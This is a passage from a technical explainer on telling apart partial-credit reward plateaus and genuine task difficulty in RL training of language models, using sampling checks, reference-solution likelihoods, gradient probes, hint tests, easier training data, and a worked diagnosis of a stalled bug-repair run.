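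A practical plan is to start with one long pair of branches. If a jump appears under the new reward, two more pairs can check whether the reward caused it. If successful groups appear without a jump, it is worth running more seeds before giving up on that reward.

### What each outcome means

A failed switch to a binary reward is hardest to interpret when no rollout succeeds. The gradient is then zero, so the policy changes only through any remaining optimizer momentum or weight decay. Training for 500 steps this way doesn't test whether the model can learn from a binary reward.

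Those steps do provide a large sample from a nearly fixed policy. With 768 rollouts per step, 500 steps without a success put the average full-solve rate below about 0.0008%. The policy therefore almost never writes a full solution now, but a policy in a deep partial-credit plateau could have the same rate. A reward that still distinguishes between failures, or training on related problems, might move such a policy towards a full solution.

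| Branch with the new reward | Unchanged branch | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Full-solve rate rises in most runs | Stays flat for as long | A partial-credit plateau |
| Rises in some runs | Stays flat | Probably a plateau, with success depending on rare rollouts; run more seeds |
| Rises | Rises at about the same time | A late jump that didn't need the new reward |
| Stays flat despite hundreds of groups with a success | Stays flat | Evidence against a plateau that this reward can fix; difficulty is more likely |
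| Stays flat with only a few successful groups | Stays flat | Too early to tell; continue the same branch |
| Stays flat with no successes under a binary reward | Stays flat | No verdict, because the binary reward never trained the policy |
| Stays flat under several rewards that do change the policy | Stays flat | Stronger evidence of genuine difficulty with this model, data and compute |
| Falls | Stays flat or rises | The new reward is worse; return to the old one |

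## Testing whether full solutions are within the model's reach

If a policy never samples a full solution, switching it to a binary reward can't show whether it could learn one. Other checks can provide evidence, and most need only more samples or a reference solution rather than more training. They are better at ruling out that full solutions are beyond the model than at confirming it, because a single sound solution shows that the model can produce one, while a hundred failures only put an upper bound on how often it does.

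### Sampling the starting model and early checkpoints

The first check is to sample the starting model and several early checkpoints many times on the stuck problems. Someone should read any successful sample to make sure it isn't a lucky guess.

If all 128 samples on one problem fail, the model's success rate on that problem could still be about 2.3%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of zero on the HAS puzzles, yet Sun and colleagues later trained it to solve nearly all of them. Fu and colleagues selected math problems that the same model had failed in all 16 attempts with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Its success rate on those problems at that limit was still 0.4%, and their reward for intermediate results improved the model more than a binary reward did.

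A short token limit can also make easy problems look hard. Qu and colleagues therefore allowed 32,000 tokens when they looked for problems that the model failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary training with a binary reward still eventually produced successes on about 6% of these problems.

Very rare solutions take many rollouts to find. At a success rate of 0.01%, it takes about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Dividing the same number of rollouts among several checkpoints can raise that chance. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that many correct solutions appear during training but are missing from the final model, and that sampling from several checkpoints raised pass@k by 4 to 19 points.

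#### Solutions that have vanished

If an early checkpoint solved a problem that the current policy no longer solves, that is strong evidence that the problem isn't too hard for the model. With the same number of samples from each checkpoint, a split of six successes to none would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and three to none about 25% of the time.

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, measure these losses for each problem by subtracting the current success rate from the highest rate at any checkpoint so far. The average over problems is the *unrecovered loss*. In one experiment, they collected the better-than-average rollouts from a GRPO run on coding problems and trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to imitate them in their original order. Success rates rose by an average of 41.8 points to their peaks and then fell by 12.4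 points. With the same rollouts in random order, they fell by only 4.3 points.

With small samples, this measure shows losses that never happened. Suppose a policy's true success rate on a problem stays at 5%, and someone draws 16 rollouts at each of 20 checkpoints. The highest measured success rate will be about 17% on average, so the policy will appear to have lost 12 points. The remedy is to pick the best checkpoint using one set of rollouts and measure its success rate on a new set.

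Policies also forget solutions under other rewards, so a lost solution doesn't prove that partial credit removed it. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer questions by searching, and rewarded only the result. The final checkpoint solved 2,808 tasks, but 4,553 tasks had each been solved by at least three of the 100 saved checkpoints. That comparison probably overstates the forgetting, since a policy with a constant 5% chance of solving a task at each checkpoint would solve it at three or more checkpoints 88% of the time. As with pass@k, measuring how much partial credit contributed requires a comparison with a binary-reward run.

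### Tracking the likelihood of a reference solution

When full solutions are too rare to sample, the practitioner can still compute how likely the policy is to write a particular one. For a problem x and a reference solution y, the log-probability is

log π(y | x) = Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A full solution's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Calculating it takes one pass through the model and has no sampling noise. In the 102-answer example, the calculation would show the full solution's log-probability falling by 1.6 by time 30, when even 1,000 rollouts contain only about two full solutions.

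The change in a correct program's log-probability between checkpoints is more informative than its level. If the program has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, its total is −150, or a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵. The policy may still solve the problem often, because an enormous number of other programs are also correct. If the average then falls by 0.01 per token, this program becomes about 20 times less likely.

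The best references are full solutions that the policy itself wrote earlier in training. The policy can assign low probability to solutions by people or other models just because of their style. In the experiment above, Shen and colleagues tracked how well the model fit earlier successful rollouts. With the rollouts in their original order, the fit to old ones stopped improving and then slowly worsened, even though the model fit new ones about as well as it did with shuffled data.

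Using several references with different algorithms helps, since a policy may drop one correct method in favour of another. For a model that reasons before it answers, the reference should include the reasoning, because the program's probability depends on it. If the likelihood of the common partial solution rises while that of every full solution falls, training is moving the policy in the wrong direction. If both rise, the result is harder to interpret, because the policy may only have learned the input handling that all programs for the problem share.

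### Measuring the direction of a single update

Li and colleagues used the same quantity to test whether the pass rate, as a reward, moves a policy towards full solutions. They call the method a gradient probe, and it works as follows:

1. Take an early checkpoint from a GRPO run with the pass-rate reward, and find problems where none of the 16 rollouts in the group is a full solution.
2. Sample solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and keep the problems where one passes every test. This left 392 problems, each with a reference solution.
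3. Compute the log-probability of the reference solution.
4. Compute the advantages of the 16 rollouts and make one small update to a copy of the policy, using only this group.
5. Compute the log-probability again. The change, Δ, is positive if the update made the reference solution more likely.

The changes clustered tightly around zero. With a binary reward, they would be exactly zero because all 16 rollouts fail. For comparison, Li and colleagues added a reworded version of the reference solution to each group and gave it a reward of 1. The update then made the reference solution noticeably more likely under both the pass-rate and the binary reward.

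They also made a separate update for each rollout in 20 randomly chosen groups. In many groups, some updates made the reference more likely and others made it less likely. These effects largely cancelled when summed.

#### Why the effects cancel

For a small update with step size η, the change is approximately

Δ ≈ η · Σ Aᵢkᵢ

Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, and kᵢ is the inner product of the gradient of that rollout's log-probability and the gradient of the reference's. This inner product measures how much making the rollout more likely also makes the reference more likely, as the overlap ρ did in the simplified model. Training logs don't contain this quantity, but this kind of probe can estimate it.

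The advantages in a group add up to zero. If every rollout has the same overlap with the reference, the update therefore doesn't move the reference at all. It helps only if the higher-scoring rollouts have more overlap. This can be seen with the four rollouts from the first section, which passed 6, 6, 3 and 1 of ten tests:

| | A (+0.94) | B (+0.94) | C (−0.47) | D (−1.41) | Sum of Aᵢkᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
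| Equal overlap | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| More overlap in high scorers | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.33 |
| More overlap in low scorers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.24 |

In all three rows, A and B make the reference more likely, and C and D make it less likely. Opposite effects within a group are therefore normal and don't indicate a fault in the reward. The sum was close to zero, which is more telling because it means the pass rate was a poor guide to overlap with the reference.

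#### What kinds of failure earned the reward

Li and colleagues use their labels for failed programs, described earlier, to explain the cancellation. In 116 of the 318 problems that had both repairable programs and programs with a wrong approach, the pass rate favoured a wrong approach. In 225 of all 392 problems, training would reinforce a wrong approach while suppressing a repairable program.

The labels depend on the judge. A second judge, GPT-5.4, found both kinds of program in only 195 to 215 problems, depending on the prompt. The labels also depend on a single reference, so a program with a sound but different algorithm and a small bug could be labeled a wrong approach. Li and colleagues don't report whether the repairable programs had more overlap in the probe, which would test their explanation most directly.

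#### Limits of the probe

The effect of a single update doesn't reliably predict the effect of hundreds. Training on a partial solution may not immediately change the probability of the reference solution, but may still make a better partial solution more likely, which then leads to a full one. Using only one reference can also miss progress, because an update could make other full solutions more likely without changing the reference's probability.

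The probe also updates and tests the policy on the same problem, while in real training, learning on one problem carries over to others. The pass-rate run did learn, and ended with about the same pass@1 as the binary run. The probe measures whether the reward moves the policy towards a solution, not whether the model could learn it, so a change near zero is compatible with both a plateau and a problem that is hard for the model.

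The probe is probably most useful for comparing rewards before starting a long run. You can rescore the same saved rollouts with a reweighted reward and repeat the probe. If the new reward makes several references more likely on most problems, it is a good candidate for the two-branch test.

### Giving part of the solution as a hint

A hint test gives the policy part of a reference solution and measures how often it can finish the rest. Suppose a problem has two hard steps, and the policy gets each right 1% of the time. It solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, but once in 100 if the hint contains the first step. *QuestA* (2025), which trains models on problems with partial solutions attached, proves more generally that, under idealised assumptions, a suitable hint reduces the number of samples needed to roughly its square root.

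The amount of help a model needs depends on the type of hint. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested models with eleven amounts of help, from no hint to the whole reference solution, reworded so that the final answer never appeared. When the hint was the beginning of the solution, accuracy hardly rose until most of the solution was visible. When the hint was the whole solution with random words masked, accuracy rose steadily as fewer words were masked. With half the words visible, most models in one family scored above 7% on grade-school math, including many that scored near zero without help. Hint thresholds are therefore comparable only between tests that use the same type of hint.

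These smooth curves are averages over many problems. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that for 68% to 75% of individual problems, success with a hint of one length didn't guarantee success with a longer one. Extra steps could distract the model, and a few key steps mattered more than the total length. The useful length also varies between problems. In *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025), a small model averaged 24.0 on math benchmarks when trained with the shortest fixed hint and 34.2 when the method adapted the length to each problem. Testing several lengths on every problem is therefore safer than searching for a single threshold.

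Testing several hint lengths creates more chances for a lucky success. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time and the hints don't help at all, ten lengths with 16 samples each will produce at least one success 80% of the time. The practitioner should repeat any promising length with new samples, and sample the problem without a hint just as often. A few attempts without a hint are not enough. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test on about 8,000 problems with four attempts at each hint level, and without hints the model failed all four on 25.56% of them. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time would fail all four attempts 41% of the time.

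| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| A short hint about the approach is enough | The model can carry out the solution but rarely finds the right start |
| Success rises gradually with more help | Several steps are unreliable |
| Only a nearly complete solution helps | Genuine difficulty is more likely |
| The model fails even with the full solution | The prompt, the token limit or the scoring program may be at fault |

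If the model succeeds when given the full solution, that shows only that it can follow the solution. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) makes this explicit by instructing the model to complete a partial solution but to verify a full one.

Running the same test on both the starting model and the current policy is also useful. If the starting model needs a quarter of the solution and the current policy needs three quarters, training has probably made full solutions harder to reach.

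#### From hinted to unhinted success

A model may be able to finish a solution that it can't start. Qu and colleagues tested whether training can fix this. For each hard problem, they gave the model beginnings of different lengths from a reference solution and used the shortest one that led to a success as a hint. They then trained the model on an equal mix of the problems with and without these hints. This increased the number of hard problems it could solve without hints by about 10%, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded.

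When Qu and colleagues used a hint prompt that told the model not to repeat or revisit the given steps, it did better with hints but worse without them. They think going back over the hint helps the model learn to reach the same point unaided. Only the success rate without hints can show whether the model has learned to do so.

If the model learns to produce full solutions when trained with hints, its size wasn't the barrier. But this isn't enough to diagnose a partial-credit plateau, because the hints add information that the original training data didn't contain.

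#### Using hints to check the reward

The same test can show whether partial credit corresponds to real progress. Fu and colleagues gave a model increasingly long beginnings of reference solutions and measured how often it went on to succeed. Their reward for intermediate results uses scores assigned by a second language model, and they chose the prompt for that model by comparing its scores with these success rates. Scores from the chosen prompt had a rank correlation of 0.856 with the success rates, compared with 0.768 for a standard prompt.

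A practitioner can apply this to the policy's own partial solutions. Suppose the policy succeeds in 2% of attempts from scratch and in 2% of attempts that continue from a program passing six of ten tests. That program earns a reward of 0.6, but starting from it doesn't make the policy any more likely to reach a full solution.

### Training on easier versions of the problem

Changing the training data can make a problem learnable even when every attempt fails across many samples, as Prakash and Buvanesh showed in their star-graph experiment. Before they changed the data, all four of their training methods failed on graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, despite runs of up to 1,000 steps or 24 hours on four H100 GPUs. They ran the two slow methods that score intermediate steps about five times as long as the others, in case success came late.

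They also checked their code on graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time at the start. All four methods succeeded on these graphs, so the failures on the large graphs were unlikely to come from simple bugs. One of the methods rewards having at least one success among several attempts. When nearly every attempt failed, its updates became very large, and the model started repeating the same characters.

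Adding easier graphs to the training data worked, but only when they required the right skills:

| Easier graphs, mixed equally with the large ones | What the model learned | Large graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | To explore two branches and then answer | Not solved |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | To look up the answer in the list of connections | Not solved |
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Search skills that carried over to the large graphs | Solved |
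| All of the above | To solve every size in the mixture | Solved |

In the first two rows, the mean reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved nearly all the easy graphs and none of the large ones. This looks like a partial-credit plateau, even though the reward was binary. Plotting the reward separately for each graph size shows the difference.

A copy of the model trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes solved about 65% of the large graphs. The model was clearly large enough, even though four methods had failed and every sample had been wrong. The task was still too hard with the original data under the definition of genuine difficulty used here, because no reward tried on that data worked.

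Easier problems don't always help, as the stall Qu and colleagues saw on hard math problems showed. Their smaller experiment, with one hard and one easy problem, suggests a reason. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while a similarly easy but unrelated one slowed it considerably. The star graphs are all versions of one task, so skills carry over more easily. Prakash and Buvanesh studied only this task and note that the result may not extend to math or code. Their method also needs an easier version that the model can already sometimes solve.

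### A worked diagnosis: SW6

Verma's bug-repair run from the first section, SW6, shows what evidence is needed to conclude that tasks are genuinely difficult for a model. The 14-billion-parameter model worked on about 280 tasks by issuing commands in an isolated environment, with at most ten turns per attempt. Its reward combined test results with partial credit for activity such as running commands.

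| | Step 16 | Step 146, when Verma stopped the run |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.196 | 0.181 |
| Highest reward | Not given | About 0.37 |
| Rollouts that passed any test | Not given | About 5% |

Over the run, token entropy fell from 0.508 to 0.296. An appendix attributes the result to "a capacity ceiling", meaning the tasks were too hard for a 14B model. The main text claims only that, with this environment, reward and number of tasks, the model didn't solve enough bugs for this kind of training to get started.

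The figures suggest a problem with the reward. If they all describe the same rollouts, the 5% that passed a test received at most 0.37 each, so they contributed at most 0.019 to the mean of 0.181. About 90% of the reward therefore went to rollouts that passed no tests. As long as the policy kept receiving credit for activity, the reward provided little training signal to change its behavior.

The policy became more predictable as entropy fell, but its reward didn't increase. This could happen in a plateau or when the tasks are too hard for the model. The reward also lacks the early rise that usually precedes a plateau, though that rise may have come before step 16. The 5% doesn't give the full-solve rate either, because a solution can pass a test without fixing the bug.

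To justify the verdict that the model wasn't capable enough, these checks would be needed, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | Result that supports the verdict | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Run the reference fixes through the tests | All of them pass | Many fail |
| Compare the likelihood of reference fixes at the start and at step 146 | No fall | A clear fall, while unhelpful changes become more likely |
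| Sample the starting model and early checkpoints, with far more than ten turns | No full fixes | Some full fixes, especially if they later vanished |
| Name the faulty file, then the function, then show part of the fix | Only a nearly complete fix helps | Naming the file or function is enough |
| Continue in two branches, one with a reward based only on tests | No rise, despite many groups with a learning signal | Full fixes become more common |
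| Add easier repair tasks | The model learns only the easier ones | It starts to solve the original tasks |
| Train a larger model in the same way | It learns to fix the bugs | It stalls too |

The first check matters because the appendix refers to the tasks as SWE-Gym, and an audit of SWE-Gym found that 55% of the tasks judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. If SW6 used such tasks, some of its failures may have been correct fixes.

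The sampling check could reasonably start with 16 rollouts on each of the 280 tasks. If all 4,480 fail, the average success rate is probably below 0.07%. Running 128 per task would take 35,840 rollouts and, if they all failed, lower that bound to about 0.008%. The turn limit needs to be much higher than ten, since the agent in *SWE-Master* kept solving more problems up to about 125 turns.

The hints would test Verma's explanation directly. Verma argues that repairing a whole repository means finding the fault across many files, working out a fix and editing the files correctly, and that a 14B model can't do all of this reliably. If naming the faulty file raises success from zero to 20%, the model can write many of the fixes and mainly fails to find the fault. Training it to find faults would then make more sense than moving to a larger model.

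The last check is the most expensive, but it is necessary to support a claim about model size. If a larger model also stalls with the same reward, tasks and turn limit, size alone doesn't explain the failure. Verma's comparison with DeepSWE, a more successful software agent, also suggests that other factors matter, since Verma attributes DeepSWE's success to richer feedback and more varied tasks as well as a specialised model. The evidence from SW6 supports the narrower claim about this training set-up, but doesn't show that a 14B model couldn't learn these repairs with a better reward.
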